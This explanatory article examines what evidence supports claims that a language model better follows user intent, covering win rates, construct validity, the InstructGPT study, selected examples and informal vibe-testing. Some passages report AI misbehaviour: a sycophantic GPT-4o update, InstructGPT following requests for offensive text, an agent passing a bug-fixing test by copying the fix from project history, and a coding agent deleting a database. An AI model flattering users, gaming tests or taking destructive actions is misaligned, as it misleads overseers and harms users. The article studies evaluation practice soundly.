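# What evidence should count when a paper claims a model better follows user intent

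## What it means for a model to follow a user's intent

A language model follows its user's intent when its response to a prompt, the user's written request, does what the user wanted, which may differ from what the user typed. Since the early 2020s, developers have trained models specifically to do this, and papers on the training methods often conclude that a new model follows intent better than an old one. Such an intent-following claim means that one model does what its users want more often, or more fully, than another. Nobody can directly observe what users want, so the evidence for such a claim is always indirect.

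### How developers train for it

After its first round of training, called pretraining, a model can only continue a text plausibly. Given a question about the capital of France, this base model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on examples of instructions with good responses, and it learns to answer that the capital is Paris. The model is still trained to predict the next piece of text, but now only the text of the responses rather than the instructions.

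Instruction tuning requires somebody to write the good responses, and for many requests people find it easier to recognize a good response than to produce one. Developers therefore also show people several responses to the same prompt and record which they prefer. To those choices they fit a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. In the most common version, the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores gives the predicted probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

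$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the responses, and *r* is the score. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model as a stand-in for the people giving feedback. The model in training generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how this process was used to turn OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

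Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and calls the reward model at best a proxy for the real objective. If raters like long or warm answers, RLHF will make answers longer or warmer whether or not any user wanted that, and similar raters in a later test will score the change as an improvement.

### What counts as intent

Suppose a user pastes in a 200-word email to a client and types "make this email shorter". In the email, the user apologizes twice for a delay, explains that a supplier sent some figures late, moves Thursday's meeting to the following Tuesday, and ends by asking the client to return a signed form by Friday.

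Suppose a user asks three models to shorten an email that sets a meeting date and requests a form by Friday. The first model deletes the last two paragraphs, which follows the literal instruction but removes the request for the form. The second returns four graceful sentences, warmer than the original, which suggest that the meeting could perhaps move and that the form is welcome whenever convenient. A stranger comparing these two versions would quite likely pick the second, even though it drops the deadline the user needs. The third model cuts one apology and the story about the supplier, and keeps the date and the deadline. That is probably what the user wanted, though another user might have considered the story the main point of the email.

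The usual definition of intent in this literature goes back to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which made behavior in accordance with the user's intentions the goal of alignment research. The paper started from the observation that a user often understands the task only implicitly. The user in the email example never typed "and keep the deadline", and might not have thought of it until the deadline disappeared. Ouyang and colleagues adopted the goal and divided intentions into explicit ones, such as following instructions, and implicit ones, such as staying truthful and avoiding biased, toxic or otherwise harmful output.

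The implicit half of that definition includes both the user's unstated wishes, such as keeping the Friday deadline, and sparing third parties from harm, which the user may not want at all. When a user asks for something harmful, the explicit and implicit halves conflict. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this conflict. They prioritized helpfulness during training but asked their raters to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A reported gain in "following intent" could therefore be a gain in obedience, accuracy or restraint.

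The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) drew finer distinctions in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, identifying six possible goals for an AI system. The table applies each goal to the email.

| Goal | The model does what ... | Applied to the email |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the user instructs it to do | Any shorter text will do, with or without the deadline |
| Expressed intentions | the user intends it to do | Cut the padding, keep the date and the deadline |
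| Revealed preferences | the user's behavior shows the user prefers | Cut to the length of the emails this user normally sends |
| Informed preferences | the user would want if rational and informed | Keep the explanation, if the user would want it on learning that the client is angry |
| Interests | is best for the user, objectively speaking | Suggest a phone call instead |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | Keep a warning that the client has a right to see |

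Gabriel rejects bare instructions as a target because an AI may follow them too literally. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and it did. In the computer game CoastRunners, an agent trained to maximize its score circled collecting points and never finished the race. Intentions are a better target, but people's intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful. Gabriel ends up favoring principles that combine several of the six goals.

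An intent-following claim concerns expressed intentions, but much of the evidence for such claims comes from choices between responses, which are closer to revealed preferences. Gabriel notes that inferring goals from choices is known to be difficult, because many different sets of goals would make the same behavior optimal. A user who picks the more graceful of two emails may have checked the deadline and decided it didn't matter, or may have liked the tone and never looked at the deadline, and the recorded choice would be the same. So a preference is evidence about intent, and sometimes good evidence, but a researcher still has to argue that it supports a conclusion about intent.

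Developers' documents now describe intent in more practical terms. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. Its example of a misunderstanding is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) separates a user's immediate desires, which the model should read "neither too literally nor too liberally", from the final goals behind the request and from background standards the user might never mention. In one of its cases, which is close to the email, a user who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want the content changed. Both companies also limit what a user may direct a model to do, so following intent in a deployed product means following it within those limits. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans,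 2026) gives a formal definition based on whether a model responds similarly to different wordings of the same intent.

### Win rates and baselines

Most intent-following claims rest on a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's response to the baseline's. The baseline is the model on the other side of the comparison, together with its prompt and settings. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, define the win rate as an average:

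$$W = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[\,P(y \text{ preferred to } y_0 \mid x)\,\right]$$

The win rate is the probability that the judge prefers a response *y* from the new model to a response *y*₀ from the baseline, averaged over many draws of a prompt *x* from the chosen collection and of both responses to it.

The formula doesn't account for ties, which judges do declare, so a researcher needs a rule for counting them. Suppose that in 200 comparisons the new model wins 110, loses 60 and ties 30. Counting each tie as half a win gives (110 + 15) / 200, or 62.5%. Leaving the ties out gives 110 / 170, or 64.7%. Counting them as failures to win gives 110 / 200, or 55%. All three figures accurately describe the same data, and a reader who doesn't know which rule was used can't compare the figure with those from other studies.

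The choice of prompts can change the result much more. If a model wins 90% of comparisons on shortening emails and 40% on writing code, its win rate is 80% on a test set with four email prompts to every code prompt, and 50% with the proportions reversed. The baseline also matters. InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons against plain GPT-3, but 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. Combining win rates against different baselines requires an assumption about how they relate. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies that A beats C about 78% of the time, but real judges may not be that consistent.

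Zhang and Ranganath prove that any evaluation that respects both the judges' preferences and how often prompts and responses occur must be a win rate, up to a rescaling of the preference probabilities. This is a good reason to use win rates to summarize preference data. But the proof takes the judges' preferences as given, so it can't show that those preferences match what users intended. If judges prefer a graceful email that leaves out a deadline the user asked for, the win rate will accurately reflect their preference, even though the email doesn't follow the user's intent.

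### From a score to a claim about intent

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. They couldn't measure a personality trait directly, so they had to ask whether a questionnaire about it captured the trait or something else. They were asking about construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what it is said to measure.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests) for language models. Of these, 78.2% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested notions. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that they measure what they claim to measure. Alignment benchmarks often had contested targets. The paper gives "harmlessness" as an example, and "intent" is hardly less contested.

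*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies a classical two-part check to benchmark scores. A valid measure should correlate with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity), and less strongly with measures of different things (discriminant validity). For example, a score for intent-following should rise when a response includes a deadline the user wanted included. If the score correlates just as strongly with word count, it may be a measure of length.

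It takes four steps of reasoning to get from "the new model won 62.5% of comparisons" to "this training method makes models follow intent better," and each step can fail even if the others hold.

1. The score is accurate. With 200 comparisons, the 62.5% in the example carries a margin of error of about six points either way. Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.
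2. The score measures intent rather than style. The judge has to notice the missing deadline and care about it more than about the tone. Ouyang and colleagues concede a further gap: their raters had not written the prompts, so what a rater took the intent to be could differ from what the user meant.
3. The prompts represent real use. A test set of tidy, self-contained instructions may contain nothing like a pasted email with its crucial line at the end. In 12.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, the test items came solely from datasets that happened to be easily available.
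4. The change in training caused the gain. A new model may also be larger than the old one, or have a better system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation). Either could produce the gain with no help from the training method.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the last three as construct, external and internal validity, and warns against treating support for one as support for another. A perfectly controlled experiment can show that a training method caused longer answers.

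The measurement theorist Michael Kane held that strong evidence for one part of such an argument can't make up for weakness in another. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds that several well-supported steps may not support a conclusion together, because the people, the task or the outcome changes between studies. Suppose one study finds that raters and users agree about shortened emails, and a second finds that raters prefer a new model on general chat prompts. Both findings may be right without showing that users will get better emails from the new model. Reynolds also cites legal-research tools that vendors advertised as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) because of how they were built. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

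A modest claim, such as "our raters preferred the new model's responses to these prompts", still needs little support beyond an accurate score. The other steps become necessary when authors replace "our raters" with "users" and "preferred" with "intended", as they do without comment in many abstracts.

Researchers offer five main kinds of evidence for the stronger claim. Selected examples are responses that the authors choose to print, often beside the baseline's response to the same prompt. In preference studies, paid raters compare responses to prompts that someone else wrote. Votes, ratings and results from users come from the people who had the intent. Win rates from a judge model come from a language model that compares responses in place of human raters. Behavioral probes test situations where a model that follows the intent behaves observably differently from one that doesn't. For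 example, a researcher puts a deadline in the last line of an email, asks for a shorter version, and checks whether the deadline is still there.

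## The evidence in the InstructGPT paper

The InstructGPT paper set the pattern for later claims that a model better follows user intent. Ouyang and colleagues trained a model on human preferences, paid people to compare its responses with an older model's, and presented the win rate as progress toward doing what users want. The models are now only of historical interest, but the researchers documented their methods in unusual detail, including how they found a prompt for the baseline, so a reader can check what the evidence supports. It had to support OpenAI's strong public claim, in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), that the new models were "much better at following user intentions than GPT-3".

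### How the comparison worked

The authors started from GPT-3 in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). Contractors wrote sample answers for about 13,000 prompts, and the authors trained GPT-3 on these answers to produce a supervised model. Contractors also ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The authors fitted a reward model to the rankings, then used it to train a supervised model further by reinforcement learning.

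About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI did this work. OpenAI chose them by testing candidates on flagging sensitive text, ranking responses and answering delicate prompts, and it looked for agreement of roughly 75% or more with its own researchers. The raters had therefore already shown that they judged responses much as the researchers did. The same team produced the training data and did the main evaluation.

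OpenAI's customers wrote the test prompts in the Playground, a web page for trying out models, while using an earlier version of InstructGPT. The authors split the data by customer, so no customer had prompts in both the training and test sets. The test set held 3,196 prompts, fewer than two per customer on average, and half were at most 49 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). In the larger collection used for the reward model, 45.6% of prompts asked for new text, such as a story or an advertisement. Another 6.6% asked for a rewrite of text the customer supplied, a task in which the model can leave out a detail such as a deadline.

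A rater saw one prompt with several responses. The rater scored each response's quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about particular failures, such as attempting the wrong task, breaking a constraint in the instruction, or making something up. The rater then ranked all the responses, with ties allowed. The authors used the 175-billion-parameter supervised model as a common baseline because its performance fell near the middle. A baseline that nearly always lost would have pushed the other models' win rates close to 100%.

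### What the raters preferred

Besides GPT-3 and the supervised baseline, the InstructGPT paper compares InstructGPT with two versions of GPT-3 that its authors trained on FLAN and T0. These are collections of public language tasks, such as classifying a text or answering questions about a passage, with instructions attached. The table gives InstructGPT's win rates with 95% confidence intervals.

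| Opponent | InstructGPT's win rate | What separates the two models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% | Demonstrations and preference training |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71 ± 4% | The same, less whatever a prompt can supply |
| Supervised baseline | 73.4 ± 2% | Preference training |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN | 78 ± 4% | The source of the training data, and preference training |
| GPT-3 trained on T0 | 79 ± 4% | The source of the training data, and preference training |

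Intervals of three or four points correspond to roughly 500 independent comparisons, so chance can't plausibly explain any of these results. Neither can model size, since raters preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

The choice of baseline makes a large difference, though. Plain GPT-3 was a base model and often didn't answer at all, which accounts for part of the 85%. Developers could already reduce this problem with a few-shot prompt, a set of worked examples placed before the customer's input. Two equally good models would each score 50%, so 85% gives InstructGPT a lead of 35 points. Adding the few-shot prompt to GPT-3 cut that lead to 21 points, a reduction of two fifths without any further training.

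The prefix used with GPT-3 may not have been the best possible one. Two of the paper's authors each spent an hour with GPT-3 and came up with two prefixes, and they chose the one that earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model. Two hours is very little compared with the effort that went into InstructGPT, and a longer search might have narrowed the gap further. Which figure to quote depends on the claim. A customer choosing between the two models without a prefix would have cared about the 85%. The 71% is a better starting point for judging how much training added to GPT-3's ability to work out a request, but it is best treated as an upper estimate.

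The comparison with the supervised baseline comes closest to isolating preference training, because both models had learned from the demonstrations. But the winning model also benefited from more human work, in the form of rankings on 33,000 prompts. So the 73.4% is a result for the preference stage as a whole and provides little evidence about reinforcement learning in particular.

The FLAN and T0 models lost to InstructGPT by wide margins, but they also lost to the supervised baseline, winning only 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons with it. That baseline had no preference training, so its advantage presumably came from demonstrations that covered a wider range of requests. Ouyang and colleagues give a similar explanation. They note that classification and question answering, which are common in public datasets because they are easy to score, made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while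 open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The comparison is good evidence that academic tasks were a poor guide to customers' requests, but much weaker evidence for RLHF. It also doesn't show how InstructGPT would have fared against the FLAN and T0 models built by other developers, because Ouyang and colleagues trained their own versions and cut the T0 dataset from 96 million examples to one million.

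These figures can also be used to check whether win rates combine as the Bradley-Terry model implies. InstructGPT beat the supervised baseline 73.4% of the time, and the baseline beat the T0 model 73.2% of the time, so InstructGPT should have won about 88% of its direct comparisons with the T0 model. It won 79%. Against the FLAN model, the prediction is 87% and the result was 78%. The authors don't say how they counted ties, and their method may explain part of the discrepancy, or perhaps raters attended to different things in different pairings. A win rate against one baseline evidently can't substitute for a win rate against another.

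### The failures that raters counted

The yes-or-no labels are more informative than a bare preference. InstructGPT attempted the customer's task more often than GPT-3 did, and more often followed explicit constraints such as a two-paragraph limit. On closed-domain prompts, such as summaries, where the response should use only information in the prompt, raters found invented facts in 21% of InstructGPT's responses and 41% of GPT-3's. These labels are about as close as the study comes to observing intent-following directly, because when a customer writes down part of their intent, such as a length limit, someone else can check whether the response follows it.

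The authors pooled these labels across the three model sizes because they had too little data for each, so the 21% and the 85% do not describe quite the same model. OpenAI's announcement gave slightly different numbers for InstructGPT and included the supervised model. The rates of made-up information were 41.4% for GPT-3, 17.2% for InstructGPT and 7.8% for the supervised model. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model overall, even though InstructGPT made things up more than twice as often.

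The supervised model may have made up less because it wrote shorter responses. The authors suspected something similar when it was the least toxic model in another test. Only 11.8% of the test prompts were closed-domain, so the overall preference mostly reflects other kinds of request. Still, on this measure, the overall winner was the worse choice for a customer who wanted a summary with nothing made up.

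The evidence on truthfulness was weaker than the paper first claimed. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. In the introduction to the first version, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, although they described the gain in their human evaluation as small but significant. They thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the improvement. In the peer-reviewed version, Ouyang and colleagues wrote only "more often".

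### The safeguards

A model trained on the preferences of forty people might please only those people, but two tests showed that InstructGPT had not simply learned the quirks of individuals. For the first test, the authors hired new raters from the same vendors. These raters had produced no training data and taken no screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters. For the second, the authors divided the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups that had supplied the data.

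Raters in the original group agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and those in the second, unscreened group 77.3%. Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree about half the time, so the raters clearly shared a standard, but they still disagreed about a quarter of the time. It is a little odd that the unscreened group agreed more, and the InstructGPT paper doesn't explain why.

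The InstructGPT paper also repeats the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, because prompts written for an earlier InstructGPT might have favored the new one. The GPT-3 prompts often look like the start of a document, such as a numbered list of baby names that breaks off at number three. GPT-3 should have performed best on these prompts. The results hardly changed, although the largest InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

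The InstructGPT paper reports where training made the model worse. DROP, a set of reading questions that call for some arithmetic, is a useful case because it is clear what the person asking wants. With no worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 scored 27.5 out of 100 and the largest InstructGPT scored 15.2. Some of the decline may be due to the form of the answers, since the scoring rewards answers that share exact words with a reference answer. With a few examples in the prompt to show the expected form, the scores were 35.3 and 33.3.

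The toxicity results are harder to classify. When prompted for respectful language, InstructGPT produced continuations with an average toxicity of 0.196 on an automatic scale from 0 to 1, against 0.233 for GPT-3. Without that request, the two models were about equal. When prompted for "maximally biased and offensive language", InstructGPT scored 0.400 and GPT-3 0.285. Ouyang and colleagues call the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation. Following them is a failure under their definition of user intent, which includes avoiding harm, but one of the paper's clearest successes if intent simply means what the user typed.

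### From the raters' choices to the customers' intent

None of these safeguards closes the gap, which the InstructGPT paper acknowledges, between what a customer wanted and what a rater thought the customer wanted. The researchers tried to narrow it by telling raters that a helpful response follows the user's intention and answers the question the user meant to ask, even if the user asked it badly. For borderline cases, however, they suggested that raters consider which response they themselves would rather receive from a customer assistant, which replaces the customer's preference with the rater's. And because truthfulness and harmlessness outranked helpfulness on most tasks, a rater could follow the instructions and still rank the response that best served the customer's purpose second.

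Raters marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of test prompts. That figure covers only the cases in which a rater noticed a problem, so it misses prompts that raters confidently misread. A rater given the client email from the earlier example couldn't have known whether the story about the supplier was padding or the whole point. Raters also didn't know where a response would be used. The authors generally told them to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, which probably removed some of the specialist requests that a stranger is most likely to misunderstand.

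To save money, most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each. This matters less for the win rate than one might expect, because careless errors pull it toward 50%. With more careful raters, InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 might well have been larger. But with one judgment per comparison, nobody can identify the prompts on which readers disagree about what the customer wanted. More raters would have solved only part of this problem, because five strangers reading the same short prompt can all make the same wrong guess, and their agreement would then look like reliability. The second group of raters doesn't protect against this, since they didn't know the customers either.

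There is some evidence that the raters preferred hedged answers, a preference customers may not have shared. InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedged answers to simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility (admitting uncertainty), and the reward model picked up the resulting preference for hedging. Raters from the same team then judged the trained model, so a hedged answer could have raised the win rate even though a customer with a simple question presumably wanted a simple answer.

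The authors used the reward model's scores to choose GPT-3's prefix and also to choose which checkpoint (a version of a model saved during training) would represent the supervised, FLAN and T0 models. A reward model predicts what raters like, so selecting with it should have improved each baseline's chances. For InstructGPT, the authors selected on quality scores from human raters, which are an even better guide. Picking the top scorer from several training runs makes it look slightly better than it is, but at the largest size they had tried only two learning rates (a setting for how much each training step changes the model), so the effect there is probably small.

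More seriously, no part of the comparison was independent of the raters' taste, since even the baselines had been selected for what raters liked. Outsiders also couldn't easily check the results. Ouyang and colleagues state in the checklist attached to the peer-reviewed version that they did not include the code and data needed to reproduce the main results.

Even a perfect reading of these customers' intent would have covered only a narrow group. OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, and the prompts came from people experimenting in the Playground, not from working products. Many customers were building something for other people, whose wishes could differ from theirs. The paper gives the example of a customer who wants to maximize the time people spend on a platform. The models that customers went on to use also weren't quite the ones in the paper,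 since OpenAI noted in its announcement that it had trained the deployed versions on the same human feedback with a "similar but slightly different" method.

The evidence supports a substantial claim about raters. Contractors whom OpenAI had selected and instructed preferred the largest InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's in about 85% of comparisons, or 71% when GPT-3 had a good prompt. They were judging short, mostly English prompts from Playground customers, and they weighed truthfulness and harmlessness as well as usefulness. The failure labels also support the claim that InstructGPT models followed explicit intent better, as far as a stranger could read it from the prompt, because they more often attempted the task and kept to the constraints that customers had written down. The only evidence about wishes that customers didn't type is the raters' guesses, since OpenAI never asked the customers.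 The paper later describes its target as "the inferred user intention", which is more accurate than the "user intent" of the abstract.

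## Selected examples and informal testing

Ouyang and colleagues also printed examples of what their models wrote. One prompt asks, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story ideas, which read like the rest of a list of writing exercises, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French.

That transcript proves that InstructGPT could follow an instruction in French, although its training prompts were nearly all in English, and it lets readers see what kind of story the model wrote. A transcript of a failure likewise proves that the failure happened. But a claim that a model better follows user intent is usually about how often it does so, and one transcript provides almost no information about that.

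The paper's appendix has the same request in Swedish. This time InstructGPT told the story mostly in English but kept the Swedish word for frog. The difference may be because the French prompt ended with "en français" while the Swedish one named no language, but two transcripts aren't enough to confirm this. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language, but say they didn't measure how often.

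### Choosing outputs and choosing prompts

A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good response on one attempt and a bad one on the next. Suppose a model that shortens the client email keeps the Friday deadline on only 30% of attempts. If its developers generate eight responses, the chance that at least one of them keeps the deadline is

$$1 - 0.7^8 \approx 0.94$$

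and they can print that one. The same arithmetic works against a baseline. If the baseline keeps the deadline on 70% of attempts, eight responses have a 94% chance of including at least one that drops it. With eight attempts for each model, the developers therefore have an 89% chance of being able to print a success from the worse model beside a failure from the better one.

Ouyang and colleagues state in the captions of their two main figures of examples that they cherry-picked the prompts to illustrate certain behaviors but did not cherry-pick the outputs. The distinction is useful, but choosing prompts can have much the same effect as choosing outputs. For example, an old and a new model might be equally good, each succeeding on 30% of attempts at any prompt. If researchers draw one response from each, the new model will succeed where the old one fails on 21% of prompts (0.3 × 0.7). After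 eight prompts, they have an 85% chance of finding at least one such contrast, which they can print without having discarded any output for that prompt. Choosing prompts has this effect only if the researchers do it after seeing the responses, and Ouyang and colleagues don't give the order in the captions.

The first figure also contains a question about the purpose of a list in a short piece of code. InstructGPT gave an explanation that wasn't quite correct. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. According to the caption, GPT-3 answers this question about half the time, so another sample could easily have shown a success. A reader who saw only the printed output would naturally conclude that GPT-3 couldn't answer.

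The second figure shows InstructGPT's mistakes. The model offered theories about why people should eat socks after meditating and declined to predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin. According to this figure's caption, GPT-3's responses understate its ability because nobody had prompted it to answer questions. Both figures compare InstructGPT with plain GPT-3 rather than the version with a few-shot prompt, which had done better against InstructGPT.

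Random sampling removes the problem of selection, but a small random sample still leaves a lot of room for failure. If a researcher reads 30 randomly drawn responses and finds the deadline in every one, the model may still drop it about 10% of the time, because a model with that failure rate would produce 30 clean responses in a row about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). In general, the highest failure rate *U* that is compatible with *n* clean responses at 95% confidence solves

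$$(1 - U)^n = 0.05$$

which works out at roughly 3/*n*. Getting the limit down to one failure in a thousand takes about 2,995 clean responses, a figure worked out in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026). Even several hundred say little about rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 520 clean responses are 77% as likely from a model that fails once in 1,000 attempts as from one that fails half as often, so seeing them should hardly change anyone's mind about which model it is. A single failure that others can reproduce, by contrast, settles whether the model can fail in that way.

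### How users test models for themselves

Many people skip formal evaluations and try a new model on their own prompts, a practice known as vibe-testing. For *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through social media, nearly all with technical backgrounds, and found that 82% had done this. The most common methods were trying tasks from one's own work (74%) and comparing models side by side (65%). Only 39% said they typically rerun a prompt to see whether the response is stable, and 10% had a consistent set of prompts, so most of these tests are open to the problems of selection and chance described above.

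When asked what matters most in a response, 92% of respondents chose correctness, 59% chose clarity and 41% chose fit with their own workflow. Only 18% chose the ability to resolve ambiguity, probably the option closest to understanding an unstated wish, although 45% said they deliberately give models vague instructions. Most (86%) had come across a model that felt significantly better or worse than they expected from its benchmark scores. They most often named workflow fit as the quality benchmarks miss.

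Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They used these and the survey to define vibe-testing as a practice in which testers personalize both the prompts and the standards by which they judge the responses. They list seven ways in which prompts vary, such as how much real-world context they include and how much they leave unsaid, and eleven aspects of judging, including clarity, mental effort and whether the model is hard to steer. For example, someone with easily offended clients might test a model on an email to the most sensitive one and judge the result by its tone, while a project manager might use the same email and check only for the deadline.

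Itzhak and colleagues tested whether this personal element changes which model wins by automating it for programming. They invented four users, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and had a language model rewrite 100 standard programming problems as each user might have asked them, keeping the task the same. They also tested neutral rewordings as a control. Judge models then took the invented user's point of view to compare the responses. If only one response contained working code, it won. Otherwise, the result depended on the judges' preferences on qualities such as clarity and tone. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 won against GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model, and against the older GPT-4o.

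| Opponent | Invented user | Original prompts | Neutral rewordings | Personalized prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | Beginner | 9% | 8% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | Advanced developer | 88% | 95% | 82% |

On the beginner's behalf, the judges nearly always preferred the weaker model with the original prompt and usually preferred GPT-5.1 with the personalized one. Personalizing the prompt did not always change which model they preferred. Between two Qwen models, the larger won 54% of the time for the beginner with either kind of prompt.

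The models' answers help explain the reversal. GPT-5.1 tended to give concise solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to write long, tutor-like answers. The original prompts never mentioned a beginner, so the judges were marking GPT-5.1 down for not meeting a preference the user hadn't stated. When the prompt included that preference, GPT-5.1 usually met it. This suggests that GPT-OSS-20B's default style happened to suit beginners, while GPT-5.1 was better at adapting when told what the user needed. A single win rate for "following the user's intent" would not show that difference.

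No real beginners took part, however. To check the judge models, six graduate students compared a sample of the responses. Pairs of students agreed with each other 94% of the time on original prompts but only 40% of the time on the eight personalized prompts in the sample, where Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond what chance would produce) was −0.17, no better than guessing. The students found the task exhausting and admitted to skimming the longest responses. Itzhak and colleagues rightly treat the personalized results as inconclusive. The experiment is good evidence that the wording of a prompt can reverse a judge model's verdict, but not that actual beginners would agree with the new verdict.

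### What examples reveal that scores miss

Informal testing is better suited to finding problems than to ranking models. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's standard evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers had reported after hands-on "vibe checks" that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI, which had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, released the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days. It later concluded that the testers had noticed a problem its metrics missed.

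This is a good argument for taking such impressions seriously, and OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative evidence even when the metrics look good. It is a weaker argument for trusting them, because the testers hadn't identified the problem as sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI also doesn't report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine.

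Reading outputs can also expose failures that an automatic check would miss. One prompt in the InstructGPT appendix contains a news passage about unemployment and instructions to write one bullet point on a positive trend and one on a negative trend, with rules about dashes, capital letters and periods. InstructGPT followed the formatting rules, but the positive trend it gave was wrong. It wrote that recent job gains had been greater than in earlier months, while according to the passage the pace of gains had slowed. A program that checked only the format would count this response as a success, and a hurried rater might too.

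Examples also let readers check what a metric means. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 recorded attempts by AI agents to operate websites and desktop software. The benchmarks had scored every attempt as a failure, but the researchers found that 15.3% of these verdicts were wrong. In one case, the scoring program rejected an answer that correctly listed the five requested book recommendations. In another, the agent had to display a battery percentage on a machine with no battery data.

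Benchmark scores can also overstate an agent's ability. For example, an agent can pass a bug-fixing test by copying the repair from the project's history. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* to argue that evaluators should read the records of what agents did. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes how reading such records showed that the prompt of one benchmark's official agent contained examples from the benchmark itself, which the researchers discovered only after they had finished evaluating the agent.

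The same kind of reading would help with win rates. If authors publish a sample of comparisons with the verdicts, a reader may notice within a few minutes that the winning emails are mostly warm ones that state no deadline. Readers can't notice this from examples that show only the new model's best work. Models trained to imitate ChatGPT, for instance, looked good in examples but did much worse in closer tests.

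### Choosing better examples

The simplest improvement is for authors to draw examples at random from the same comparisons that produced the win rate, using a rule they set in advance and report. Dong and colleagues published the random seed they used to shuffle the agents' attempts and the number they took from each benchmark, so others can check the selection. They also note that because they sampled only recorded failures, their audit can't estimate how many recorded successes were wrong.

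When authors don't state a rule for choosing examples, readers can't tell an innocent selection from a flattering one. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes this problem in research on classifying data such as sensor readings, where authors often report results on only some of the archive's datasets without explaining the choice. To show how much this matters, the paper made a worthless idea look very good by reporting results on only 20 chosen datasets. It stresses that many researchers who report on a subset may not have meant to deceive. Readers face the same problem when a paper calls its transcripts "representative" without explaining how the authors chose them.

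Hand-picked examples are still useful because a random sample will usually miss rare behavior. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a few confirmed incidents, such as a coding agent deleting a database, may be enough for a safety finding, because the claim is only that such incidents happen. For other claims, authors can at least report how many candidates they chose from. Ouyang and colleagues did this for part of their appendix, stating that they chose five of 15 prompts to show a range of tasks. They also note that GPT-3 answers the code question half the time, which is more useful because it shows how often the behavior occurs.

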